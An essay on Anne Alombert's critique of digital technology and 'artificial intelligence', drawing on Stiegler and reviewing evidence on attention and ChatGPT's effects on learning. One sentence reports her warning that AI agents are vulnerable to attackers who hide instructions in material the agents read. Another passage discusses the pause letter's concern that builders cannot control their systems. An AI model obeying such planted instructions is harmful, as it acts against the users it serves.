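# Anne Alombert's "Schizophrénie numérique" and its diagnosis of a crisis of mind

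## The book, its author and the ideas it borrows from Bernard Stiegler

*Schizophrénie numérique* ("Digital Schizophrenia") is a short book by the French philosopher Anne Alombert. The Paris publisher Allia published it in 2023 with the subtitle *La crise de l'esprit à l'ère des nouvelles technologies* ("The crisis of mind in the age of new technologies"). Alombert argues that talk of intelligent machines hides what the digital industries do to people's attention, memory and powers of expression. Most of her concepts come from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher of technology she worked with for several years. This account of her argument draws on her interviews and articles, and on Jason Q Han's *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert*, a review of the English edition.

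The book came out within months of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. By the summer of 2023 Alombert was discussing it in an interview with Jean-Baptiste Ghins in *La résistance, germe de l'espérance ?* (2023), an issue of the Belgian quarterly *En Question*. She told him that philosophy is first of all a questioning of the words people use, and she doubted that anyone had seriously examined expressions such as "artificial intelligence", "conversational agent" or "virtual reality". She wanted to ask how ChatGPT automates faculties of expression and thought, and to leave its supposed intelligence aside. Her publication list at Université Paris 8 includes four articles on ChatGPT from April 2023 alone.

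### Alombert's career

Alombert studied at the École normale supérieure in Lyon and wrote her thesis at Université Paris Nanterre under the philosopher François-David Sebbah. According to her CV at Université Paris 8 (2024), where she teaches contemporary French philosophy, the thesis compares how Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon treated the human and the technical in the 1960s. Both philosophers matter for the later book. Simondon studied the inner workings of machines and distrusted judgements based only on their results. Alombert retells his example of the calculator, which reaches the same sum as a person by quite different operations, in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), her conversation with Henri Verdier and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine. Derrida wrote about writing, and in particular about Plato's objections to it.

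From 2016 to 2020, Alombert helped design a research programme that Stiegler directed in Plaine Commune, a group of suburbs north of Paris, through his association Ars Industrialis. She co-wrote *Bifurquer* (2020) with him and a larger collective. She described him to *En Question* as "a philosopher with whom I worked and who influenced me a lot".

In February 2021 she joined the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the French government on digital policy. Her statement in its press kit (Conseil national du numérique, 2021) is fairly hopeful. She wrote that digital change brings risks of automation and disruption, but that it can lead to collective practices that take care of minds and societies if people reflect on it and steer it. She was one of four members who led the renewed council's first publication, *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs*, on digital technology in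 the service of knowledge. She published her critique of the digital industries during her membership, which ended in 2025. In June of that year, the government announced a successor body with artificial intelligence in its name, as ActuIA reported in *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*.

### The echo of Valéry

The subtitle repeats the title of a well-known essay by the poet Paul Valéry, "La crise de l'esprit", published in 1919, when the First World War had left Europe exhausted. A century later, the lecturer Matthieu Creson related the essay to the apparent failure of the Enlightenment belief that progress in science and knowledge would bring moral and political progress. The French word *esprit* covers both mind and spirit, and Valéry applied it to a whole civilisation. Alombert also uses it broadly, calling mind "always individual and collective"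 in the 2026 conversation.

It is unclear whether the book discusses Valéry. Han's review quotes the phrase "crisis of (collective) mind" without mentioning Valéry's essay, and Valéry is absent from the bibliography of *Panser les écrans et les esprits* (2024), Alombert's paper on closely related themes. She may have picked up the phrase through Stiegler, whose *De la misère symbolique* is in that bibliography. Its cover text describes a struggle against the attempt to liquidate the "valeur esprit" (value of mind), another of Valéry's expressions. Whatever the phrase's source, the subtitle indicates the scale of Alombert's claim, which concerns a crisis in the mental life of societies and not only individual concentration.

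### How supports of memory help and harm

Stiegler's argument starts from the claim that thinking takes place partly outside the individual brain. In the passage that Alombert quotes in *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »* (2025), he grants that mental life has its roots in the brain, but says it also passes through the symbols that a society shares, and therefore through other people's brains. Artificial supports of memory, such as inscriptions, books and recordings, connect those brains. Stiegler uses the term exteriorisation for placing a mental activity in an outside support. Someone who writes a shopping list exteriorises a small act of remembering, and a city that carves its laws in stone does the same for all its citizens. As Han points out, Alombert doesn't assume that there was a golden age before such supports existed. In her account, people also take back in what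 they have exteriorised.

Organology is the study of minds through the relations between living bodies, technical objects and social institutions. On this view, human memory belongs to notebooks, archives and schools as well as to the brain. In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, Alombert concludes that no purely human intelligence exists and that intelligence has always been artificial, "from flint tools to ChatGPT". On her account, comparing human intelligence with machine intelligence treats them as two rivals when they have always been part of one relation.

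A person with a pencil may well form a joint system with it, but one can still ask whether a chatbot does a given piece of work better than that person. Alombert, though, is interested in what happens to people's own abilities once they do their work with the chatbot, which this comparison leaves out.

If minds depend on their supports, a new kind of support should change what minds do. Stiegler distinguishes literal recording (writing), analogue recording (radio, television) and digital recording. Alombert's 2024 paper traces the idea through the analogue media of the twentieth century. Günther Anders argued in 1956 that photographs help people to remember, but that memories turned into objects impoverish the activity of remembering and eventually replace it. He wrote that tourists inject themselves with photographs like a remedy, for fear of forgetting the moment, and so fail to live it.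 Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer had made a related complaint about cinema in 1944, that films supply images spectators would otherwise have had to imagine and run too fast for them to reflect. Alombert presents these as philosophers' observations, without measurements of memory or imagination to support them.

Alombert told *En Question* that digital technology is a further stage in this history. It records speech, images and sound, as analogue media did, but it also records activity, because nearly everything people do online leaves a trace. It reduces all of this to binary data on which algorithms can perform calculations.

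Plato's *Phaedrus* illustrates how a support for memory can do harm. Socrates tells an Egyptian legend in which the god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Theuth intends writing as a remedy, but Thamus predicts that people who rely on it will stop recalling things for themselves and will seem wise without having learned anything.

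On Alombert's reading both are right, and the outcome depends on what readers and writers do. Writing preserves knowledge from one generation to the next, which unaided memory could not do. It becomes a poison when the people who pass on and receive that knowledge no longer recall, absorb, interpret and transform it. At the start of the dialogue, for example, Phaedrus arrives with a speech by the orator Lysias under his cloak. If he only reads it aloud, he relies on the scroll for memory and on Lysias for the thinking. If he learns it, finds its faults and tries to compose a better one, as Socrates then does, he uses the scroll to exercise his own mind. In Alombert's account the difference is also political, since citizens could use writing to prepare reasoned debate and sophists could use it to manipulate them.

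Derrida examined the double meaning of the Greek word *pharmakon*, both remedy and poison, in his 1968 essay "La pharmacie de Platon". Stiegler extended the idea from writing to every technology that records. In his work and Alombert's, "pharmacological" means having this double character.

The second historical case is Kant's "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), which urges readers to use their own understanding and mocks those who find it easier not to. If I have a book to understand in my place, an adviser to act as my conscience and a doctor to decide my diet, Kant writes, I need not trouble myself: "I do not need to think, so long as I can pay." Alombert sees the same problem here as in the *Phaedrus*, with print in place of the scroll. Books bring knowledge into public life, but they replace thought when readers repeat them uncritically. In 2025 she updated Kant's line so that one pays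 for a ChatGPT subscription. The parallel is only partial, because Kant lists the book alongside two people and criticises reliance on anyone else's judgement, whatever the medium. His remark also presents thinking as a service that others sell, an idea absent from the legend of Theuth.

Stiegler calls the harmful outcome proletarianisation. He takes the term from Marx and widens it to mean that people lose knowledge when they exteriorise it in a machine and cannot take it back. The original case is the worker whose skill passes into the machine tool. A composer who writes down a sonata and goes on playing it also exteriorises the music, but keeps the ability. The loss occurs when the practice stops and only the machine can still do the work. Alombert applies the idea to writing and speaking, which people now hand over to chatbots. She and Stiegler also use the term "short-circuit" for when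 a technology delivers a result without the mental or social activity that used to produce it.

Writing did not, in the end, leave the Greeks without memory or thought, but Stiegler's theory of epochs, as Alombert set it out in *En Question*, gives a reason not to conclude from the *Phaedrus* that alarms of this kind pass. In this theory, a technical change is only an upheaval until people develop the new knowledge and institutions they need to adopt it collectively, and only then does it found an epoch. Alombert thinks digital change arrives too quickly for that, a condition Stiegler called "disruption". She read the 2023 letter in which Elon Musk and others asked for a slowdown in AI research as a symptom of disruption. Lemoine notes that some 2,900 years separate the invention of writing, around 3300 BC, from Socrates' questions about it, and that nobody has had anything like that long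 with AI.

This reply makes the theory compatible with any outcome. If a technology turns out well, the theory can explain this by the practices through which people took it back, and if it turns out badly, by the absence of those practices. The idea of the pharmakon is therefore useful for directing attention to whether people still practise what they have handed over, but only evidence about particular technologies can show whether they do.

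Lemoine and Alombert disagree somewhat about what turns a pharmakon from a remedy into a poison. Lemoine described it to her as a matter of dose, like a drug that heals or kills depending on the quantity. Alombert replied that algorithmic technology is pharmacological, but that it becomes a poison when private companies appropriate it for profit against the interests of the population, which she thinks is happening now. This view does not commit her to rejecting the technology. In a paper from the same year as the book, Alombert (2023) had already argued that digital tools hold unprecedented possibilities for contribution, despite the companies that dominate them.

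### The English edition

*Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays*, a 146-page paperback from K. Verlag, is Alombert's first monograph in English. Its translator, Daniel Ross, has translated many of Stiegler's books into English. According to *Mécréance and the exhaustion of certainty*, Ross and Alombert both belonged to what Stiegler called the Internation Collective, a group of some two dozen collaborators with whom he wrote *Bifurquer*.

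K. Verlag announced the edition for May 2025 in *Now Online*, a notice about Han's review, which had appeared in the journal *Alienocene* on 4 April 2025. The press later gave the publication date as 11 September 2026, and it was still taking pre-orders in late August of that year. Whether copies went out in September is unconfirmed.

Han describes the book as four essays and a coda. The first essay explains mind as a circulation between people and their technical and symbolic surroundings, since for Alombert it "is simply not a thing at all", and introduces the technologies that companies design to influence users. The second discusses how digital environments are used to govern behaviour, and misleading comparisons between thought and computation. The third covers generative AI, including its use of natural resources and of low-paid workers in Kenya, and the fourth draws these arguments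 together. The coda discusses Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of biology and medicine who criticised Descartes for explaining living bodies on the model of machines. Canguilhem reversed the explanation and treated tools as an extension of life. Han traces Alombert's organology to both Canguilhem and Stiegler.

Neither K. Verlag nor Han says which parts come from the 2023 book. The title suggests that the volume contains the French text along with other pieces. The essay on mind is closest in theme to the French subtitle, but that is weak evidence that it comes from the French book. The coda probably comes from elsewhere, since Alombert also published a chapter on Canguilhem and Stiegler in the collection *Objets vivants* in 2023. A passage in the English volume is therefore good evidence of what Alombert thinks, but weaker evidence of what she wrote in *Schizophrénie numérique*.

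## What the word schizophrenia means in the title

The title refers to a split in how societies talk about digital technology, though Alombert's publisher, K. Verlag, and her reviewer, Han, describe the two sides differently. On its page for the English edition, K. Verlag contrasts transhumanists, who celebrate "intelligent machines" and hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits, with a growing body of research on the harm that screens and platforms do. Han also puts the enthusiasts on one side, but on the other he puts people Alombert disagrees with. He describes them early in his review as critics who think AI violates the sanctity of human life, and by the end as people who fear that it will destroy the world.

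In the publisher's version, one side is right and readers should listen to the research, while in Han's version both sides are mistaken and Alombert wants to get out of the quarrel. What she told En Question in the year the French book came out fits Han's version better. She said that people end up discussing "the digital in general", either with a completely naive faith in progress or with a purely reactive belief in decline. She had just described social networks that would let users create works together, which exist in part but receive little money or political support. Arguments for or against digital technology as a whole leave no room to ask which networks are worth building. She didn't use the word schizophrenia in that answer, so the connection with the title is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

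Alombert writes about scattered attention, but she doesn't call it schizophrenia in her interviews or her 2025 articles, though the title alone might suggest that devices divide the user's own mind. She has even described one kind of inner division as healthy. In the 2026 conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, she drew on Pierre Legendre, a historian of law and psychoanalyst, to explain what happens when people recognise their reflection as an image. They see that the image both is and is not them, so they no longer quite coincide with themselves. This gap lets people refer to themselves and notice that they need language and other people. She worries that chatbot users, like Narcissus at the pool, mistake a reflection of themselves for somebody else and so lose the gap.

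### Mind as an exchange among people

Alombert's diagnosis applies to societies because she thinks mind circulates between people and their supports. In a passage Han quotes, Alombert describes the supposed "properties" of humanity as "processes of symbolic exchange" and rejects the idea that they unfold inside heads or brains.

She gives some grounds for this view in the 2025 article *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on language and the anthropologist Jack Goody's work on writing for the idea that symbols change how people think as well as carrying messages. One of Goody's examples was the written list, which lets people sort and compare items in ways that speech hardly permits. Alombert had already applied this idea to psychology in her 2023 talk to a seminar on mental health, where she proposed that nobody can study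 memory, attention or learning apart from the supports that surround people.

A crisis of mind can therefore occur without anybody being ill. If most people in a country let a chatbot draft their letters, their shared language would narrow as fewer unusual phrases entered it, even if everyone's brain was healthy. Alombert thinks this would affect far more than style, because she holds that new ideas in science, art or politics begin when someone interprets inherited material in an unexpected way. She also gives a collective meaning to *bêtise* (stupidity) in the title of her next book on the subject, *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025). In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, she defined it as a collective loss of meaning, not a defect in anyone's intellect.

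These examples don't establish the claim that mind is "not a thing at all". A plant depends on sunlight, but the sun is not part of the plant, and someone could likewise accept that thinking depends on writing and still locate the thinking in the brain. Alombert also considers the brain, citing the reading researcher Maryanne Wolf on how a change of medium alters connections between neurons. Her diagnosis requires only the weaker claim that shared supports shape what individual minds can do. If that is true, a change in the supports can harm many people at once, and treating them one by one will not remove the cause.

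### The case against "artificial intelligence"

In June 2023 Alombert published an article in the newspaper *L'Humanité* whose title, as listed by Université Paris 8, begins "Il n'y a pas d'intelligence artificielle" ("There is no artificial intelligence"). It proposes the term "digital automata" instead. This seems to contradict her remark that intelligence has always been artificial, but the two claims are compatible if intelligence belongs to the relation between people and their tools. The mistake would then be to attribute intelligence to the tool alone.

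Her 2025 article takes the history of this mistake from Simondon and from Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis. In 1958 Simondon criticised a "mythical representation of the robot", in which people treat machines as their doubles and credit them with a soul and a separate existence, although people design, build and use them. Alombert reports that in a 1980 lecture, "Le cerveau et la pensée" ("The brain and thought"), Canguilhem listed "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence" among the expressions that people were misusing. He accepted the computer as a scientific model for studying the brain, but objected when advertisers took up the metaphor and the research model became propaganda that hid the people who make decisions "behind the anonymity of the machine".

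Alombert herself objects that the metaphor misdescribes what the machines do. She told Verdier and Lemoine that asking whether an algorithm is intelligent or stupid is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. Language models calculate probable sequences of signs, and she considers it an abuse of language to say that they speak. Lemoine asked why a model of language should be different from a model of a storm, which people accept as science if the rain arrives on time, even though meteorologists don't know every physical law behind it. She answered that storms existed before meteorology, and that people spoke before language models existed. She added that a forecast doesn't produce the storm, whereas software that completes a sentence changes what people write.

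The last point about the effects of prediction is a good one, but neither it nor Simondon's example of the calculator settles whether the word "intelligent" applies. A calculator adds in its own way, and people use the same verb for it as for themselves without supposing that it has a mind. "Intelligent" could work the same way, meaning that a system can solve a wide range of problems by whatever method. Alombert cites Alan Turing, who conceded in 1950 that calling a machine a thinker would require a change in the usual meaning of "think", but in the same paper he predicted that usage would change in this way by the end of the century. Her chair comparison works only if intelligence means what it means in a living person, which is the point in dispute.

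Alombert also objects that ranking humans and computers on one scale requires describing a human being as a system that receives inputs, calculates and produces outputs. Someone who accepts that description has little reason to object when an employer replaces people with machines that calculate better, and may start to expect people to be as programmable as their machines. Alombert thinks people acquire automatic habits but can break them by interpreting a situation afresh or making a decision that no rule dictates. Han connects this to her criticism of "nudge" theory, which holds that because people often choose badly, someone should arrange their surroundings to steer them. A designer who thinks of users as predictable mechanisms will see little value in giving them time to interpret anything.

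Canguilhem's complaint about hidden decision-makers seems the strongest part of the case, because it holds however capable the machines become. Alombert gives two examples in the 2026 conversation. If people think of a program as a learner, they may feel it should be free to learn from anything online, and forget to ask whether a company ought to pay the people who wrote the material. If they think of robots as persons, they may debate robots' rights instead of protecting workers who lose their jobs. In both cases, the vocabulary turns a dispute between groups of people into a question about the nature of a machine.

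### The letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which aims to reduce existential risks from technology, published an open letter about AI. The signatories asked laboratories to stop work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so that humanity could take stock of the risks (Worldcrunch, 2024). Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, an adviser to the institute.

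Alombert first treated the request as a symptom of change too rapid for societies to absorb, which suggested that the signatories had noticed something real. She was harsher in her 2025 article, where she examined their vocabulary. They had warned of "digital minds" that threatened humanity's future, and she placed this warning in the same mythology as the work of Ray Kurzweil, a transhumanist and Google engineer who has written about "spiritual machines" since the 1990s. Kurzweil looks forward to a superintelligence that surpasses human abilities and the signatories feared one, but in Alombert's view both imagine a mind arising inside the machine. This helps to explain how enthusiasts and alarmists could be two halves of a single cultural condition.

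She proposes replacing the question of machine minds with one about work. Earlier industrial revolutions automated manual labour, and she thinks the present one automates mental activity too. Programs already read and write code, and language models now produce text on an industrial scale. For her, the important question is how this affects people's ability to think for themselves and form relationships through a shared culture, since both depend on expression.

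Her question is worth asking, but it doesn't answer the signatories. A system can be dangerous without being conscious. A computer virus, for example, can shut down a hospital. The letter's argument rests on what AI systems can do and whether anyone can control them. In the French translation that Les Echos printed as *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*, the signatories begin with systems whose intelligence can compete with that of humans, then describe laboratories racing to build ever more powerful "systèmes numériques" (digital systems). The English text has "digital minds" there. The translator removed the phrase that Alombert objects to without changing the warning.

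Simondon's reminder that people design and build machines doesn't answer the warning either. It shows that someone is responsible for a machine, but the signatories complained that the builders could not understand, predict or reliably control what they had built. Verdier made a related point when he told Alombert and Lemoine that fears of an AI starting a nuclear war always assume that it has no grasp of reality. On that view, the lack of a mind is part of the danger. Alombert herself mentioned a risk of this kind later in the conversation, when she said that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, are vulnerable to attackers who hide instructions in the material the agents read.

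She doesn't deny that the technology is dangerous, but says Simondon and Canguilhem suggest that the problem has been badly posed. Her case is better understood as one about priorities, in which talk of future minds draws attention away from companies already changing how people live. The letter only partly supports that charge, because its signatories also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) was more generous to the signatories in *Moratoire artificiel*, where he found as many good reasons in their appeal as confused procedures.

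By 2026 Alombert had proposed something like a pause herself. She asked Verdier and Lemoine why digital companies do not study side effects before releasing a product widely, as drug companies do. She would apply this test to services such as chatbots for teenagers, while the signatories wanted to halt the training of stronger models. She was also wary of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow chosen values or goals. She accepted the aim but asked who had agreed on the values, and said that a well-aligned chatbot could still be a product that nobody should offer to adolescents. This is a serious objection to letting companies choose the values, but it leaves open how anyone would keep a powerful system to those values once a society had agreed on them.

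### The psychiatric metaphor

Schizophrenia is a severe mental disorder. Psychiatrists diagnose it from symptoms such as delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and a loss of motivation or emotional expression, which persist for months and disrupt a person's life. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler introduced the name in 1908, from Greek words for "split" and "mind". He was describing a loosening of the connections between mental functions such as thought and feeling, not a split into two personalities. Psychiatrists diagnose people who experience distinct identities with a separate condition, dissociative identity disorder.

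In everyday French, as in English, people call a government "schizophrenic" when its policies contradict each other, and Alombert's title relies on that usage. Patients' and families' associations object that this usage spreads a false idea of the illness and adds to the stigma of a diagnosis that people already find hard to disclose. The name of the illness can have similar effects. In 2002 Japanese psychiatrists abandoned a term that meant "mind-split disease" after a federation of patients' families asked for a change.

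The objection is more awkward for Alombert because she wants philosophers to question the words people use, and endorses Canguilhem's complaint about scientific terms that become advertising commonplaces. "Schizophrenia" has similarly spread from medicine to newspaper columns. It also suits her theory badly, since doctors diagnose the disorder in individuals and she wants to describe a condition of societies. The title thus encourages readers to think she means that users are divided, a misreading her account of mind should prevent. Replacing the word with "contradiction" or "double discourse" would not weaken her argument.

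Han ends his review by comparing the title with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari also used schizophrenia in more than its clinical sense. They preferred the schizophrenic out walking to the neurotic on the analyst's couch, because they saw in schizophrenia a process that escapes the family triangle of father, mother and child through which psychoanalysts interpreted desire. Han sees a similar opening in the split Alombert describes, since the quarrel over AI may lead people to a better account of mind. But the resemblance is limited, because Deleuze and Guattari found something liberating in the schizophrenic process, though they did not recommend the illness, while K. Verlag presents digital schizophrenia as a condition to break free from. Elsewhere, Alombert borrows a different idea from Guattari, that of a mental and social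 ecology alongside the environmental one.

Alombert's later vocabulary is more exact. The subtitle of her 2025 article on the pharmacology of AI calls for a "psycho-socio-pathologie de la vie numérique", a study of the psychological and social disorders of digital life. The phrase recalls Freud's *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, and she opens the article with a passage from another of his books, in which he calls man a "prosthetic god" whose added organs still give him trouble. She proposes a "psychopolitical clinic" to examine the effects of digital services and look for remedies. She applies it to commercial social networks and then to generative AI, asking how each affects individual faculties and relations between people.

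This "clinic" has no patients, diagnostic criteria or trials of treatment. Its remedies are mostly changes to the services, such as transparent algorithms and smaller models for particular tasks. Even so, the 2025 wording corrects the main fault of the earlier title by placing the disorder in the relation between people and the services they use. It also makes the diagnosis easier to test, because researchers can investigate whether a particular service weakens attention or isolates its users.

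## How platforms and generative AI are said to weaken attention, memory and expression

Alombert says that social networks and chatbots harm their users in different ways, but she connects them because both make predictions from large amounts of data. A network predicts which video a person will want to watch next, and a chatbot predicts which words will suit a request. Her 2025 article on the pharmacology of AI cites the 2023 book for its discussion of how designers build interfaces to influence users.

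### How a feed holds its users

Alombert starts from the attention economy, a business model in which companies capture people's attention and sell it to advertisers. This model is older than social media. In her 2023 seminar talk, Alombert recalled that in 2004 Patrick Le Lay, the head of the French television channel TF1, described his job as selling available brain time to Coca-Cola.

A television channel shows everyone the same programme, but a platform can choose for each user because it records what that person watches and skips, and its software compares that record with other people's. Alombert cites a 2022 investigation of TikTok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The investigators opened accounts as 13-year-old girls and lingered for a few seconds on posts about body image and mental health. By her account, TikTok was recommending many videos about suicide two minutes later.

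The company then has to keep the user on its platform. B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford, introduced the term "persuasive technology" for digital products designed to change what people do or think. Alombert's main example is infinite scrolling, which the designer Aza Raskin created. When a page ends, readers must click to continue, which gives them a moment to decide whether they want to. Infinite scrolling removes that moment by loading new material as they scroll. Notifications bring back people who have left.

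Alombert thinks that people who spend hours this way find it harder to concentrate on anything for long. She borrows the term "hyperattention" from the American media theorist Katherine Hayles, who used it for attention that moves quickly among several streams. Users also lose time for reflection, because the next clip arrives before they have thought about the last one. Stiegler added that prediction affects what people expect and want. If software predicts a wish before a person has formed it, and the person follows the suggestion, behaviour drifts towards the average.

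The claim about averages seems to conflict with Alombert's claim that recommendations shut people into bubbles that suit their existing opinions, since bubbles should make groups of users more different from each other. Both claims can be true if people become more like others in their own group while the groups move apart, as one would expect when software recommends what similar users liked. But Alombert bases her argument for this drift on how the software works, and offers no measurements of it.

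### Evidence on attention

Hayles, a literary scholar, published her essay "Hyper and Deep Attention" in 2007, before Instagram and TikTok existed. It appeared in *Profession*, a journal for teachers of language and literature. She used surveys of young people's media habits, other researchers' work on the brain and teachers' impressions of their students, but ran no experiment. She also saw advantages in hyperattention for people who have to follow several changing things at once. Alombert agrees that hyperattention is not harmful in itself, but she told the 2023 seminar that Hayles's work had "shown" psychological effects, which overstates what an essay of this kind can establish.

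Newer research gives Alombert better support. In *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined 71 studies with nearly 100,000 participants and found that heavier users of short videos tended to do worse on measures of attention and self-control. The association was moderate and doesn't show which came first, since people who already struggle to concentrate may prefer short videos.

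Castelo and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing cause and effect in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention*. They asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages, and the participants improved on a computer test of sustained attention. Many did not keep the block on for the whole period, and it removed maps and news as well as feeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether infinite scrolling in particular was responsible. It does suggest that constant internet access weakens concentration and that people can recover some of their concentration fairly quickly.

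Alombert's own figures are less useful because they describe how people behave inside one app. In a footnote, she cites a March 2025 report that 86% of TikTok videos last less than a minute and that viewers watch clips of 30 seconds to a minute for an average of 6.9 seconds. Someone who flicks through these clips may still read a novel in the evening.

### A student essay with ChatGPT

Suppose a student has twenty minutes to answer the question "Should we always think before we speak?" Working alone, she might remember a careless remark that hurt a friend. She would then have to connect that memory to a general point, imagine a reader who values spontaneous honesty, and find words to answer that reader. Even if she does all this badly, she gets practice at it.

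If the student gives the question to ChatGPT instead, the system calculates which signs will probably follow her request and produces an essay from them. The essay may include a careless remark and a hurt friend, though these come from nobody's memory. The student reads the result, changes a few phrases and submits it. In a passage Han quotes from the English edition, Alombert writes that users hand over both their memory and their "faculties of synthesis, reflection and imagination".

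When a student uses ChatGPT for an essay, Alombert is more concerned about the student's later essays than about that one. With less practice, the student finds the blank page more daunting and turns to ChatGPT sooner, until eventually she can't do without it. Stiegler called this process proletarianisation.

The early steps need little proof, since a person who doesn't write an essay doesn't practise writing it. The later steps depend on how often she delegates her writing, whether she writes elsewhere, and what she asks ChatGPT to do. If she drafts the essay herself and then asks for objections, she may practise more than she would have alone.

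### The MIT study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025) examined almost exactly this case, comparing students who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with Google search, or with no online tools. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted the study in June 2025, two years after *Schizophrénie numérique* came out, and Alombert has cited it repeatedly since.

The team recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, and 54 completed the first three sessions, 18 in each group. Participants had twenty minutes per essay, and the topics included the question about thinking before speaking. They wore caps with electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers also interviewed them, analysed the wording of the essays and had teachers and an AI system mark them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session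 and chose from topics they had already written about. This time, those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

The researchers used the EEG recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one electrode predicted activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in the students without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users reported difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, and none quoted it correctly. By the third session, six still could not. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays.

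Only the fourth session tested what happened after people stopped using ChatGPT. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of those who had worked without tools from the beginning. The researchers called the possible long-term harm of saving effort in this way "cognitive debt". Connectivity also rose in the students who moved from unaided writing to ChatGPT, and they remembered their essays better. Kosmyna suggested that it may matter when students start using such a tool.

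The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists limitations that include the small number of participants and the use of only one chatbot and one kind of task. EEG also cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain, for example in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Kosmyna added in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that higher connectivity can be a sign of deep engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or overload. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may require different mental resources from writing a new one.

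Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, were more critical. They calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna's team had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it chose them or corrected for their number. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself on the direction of the fourth session's quoting results. And they noted that the Google group, which also had outside help, quoted its essays as well as the unaided group did.

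The result for the Google group counts against the idea that every outside support creates a cognitive debt, but it fits Alombert's argument that someone using a search engine must still choose keywords, judge websites and decide what to use, while a chatbot spares the user that work. The simplest reading of the experiment is that people remember little of a text they did not compose, which supports the first half of her account. The experiment's evidence for the second half, in which users lose an ability they once had, comes from a fourth session with nine former ChatGPT users.

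Alombert made a much stronger claim in her 2025 article, writing that using ChatGPT produces "atrophie cérébrale" (brain atrophy), that regions involved in connecting meanings and creating ideas "are no longer activated", and that a return to normal brain activity becomes very difficult without the tool. Her footnote cites a French magazine's summary of the study, from which she took the word "atrophy". In medicine, atrophy means that tissue wastes away, but the researchers took no images of brain tissue. They found weaker connectivity in ChatGPT users than in other writers, but did not find that any regions had stopped working. They also did not establish a normal level of brain activity that anyone failed to return to.

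The researchers themselves had objected to this kind of language. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to use words such as "harm", "damage" or "brain rot" about the results. That summer, in an article from Université Laval in Quebec, Marois, Boily and Ramon Alaman (2025) also warned French-speaking readers against hasty conclusions. When Alombert discussed the study with colleagues in the 2026 conversation, she dropped the word "atrophy" and noted that the study was a preprint. But she still cited it as showing that people who delegate their expression become unable to do without the technology.

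### Other studies of AI and learning

Larger studies give a better idea of when delegation does harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had an ordinary chatbot, one had a version instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and one had no chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with no chatbot, but 17% lower in an exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than those with no chatbot and about the same in the exam.

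This is much stronger evidence for Alombert's mechanism than the EEG recordings, because the researchers assigned the tools at random and tested what students could do without them. But it shows that students learned less, not that they lost anything they already knew.

There is also longer-term evidence from ordinary use. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their chatbot use, summarizes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Other changes in schools during those years may have contributed, but the delegation account does predict the drop in study time.

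Some students learn more with AI. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Their teachers had designed the tutor to take them through problems step by step. They tested the students on two topics right after the lessons, so the study provides little evidence about a whole course or about students who use ChatGPT on their own. But it does show that AI assistance doesn't have to replace the student's thinking.

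It is harder to establish whether students drift into dependence. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) surveyed 299 students of science and technology and proposed a "cognitive debt cycle" in which delegation weakens skills and weaker skills encourage more delegation. Alombert's second and third essays give a similar account. The paper presents the cycle only as a possibility, since a survey can't follow a skill as it declines. It did find that older students and those with more experience of AI were no more careful in using it, so students may not simply grow out of the habit. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* claims that AI helps experts and hinders beginners, which suggests that students may not be more careful because they don't yet have the knowledge to check an answer.

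One use of "cognitive debt" is closer to Alombert's idea of a collective mind. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the researcher Storey applies the term to teams whose members gradually lose their shared understanding of the software they maintain. Programmers in such a team might still write good code individually even if none of them could explain how the whole system works.

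### Does generated text reinforce averages?

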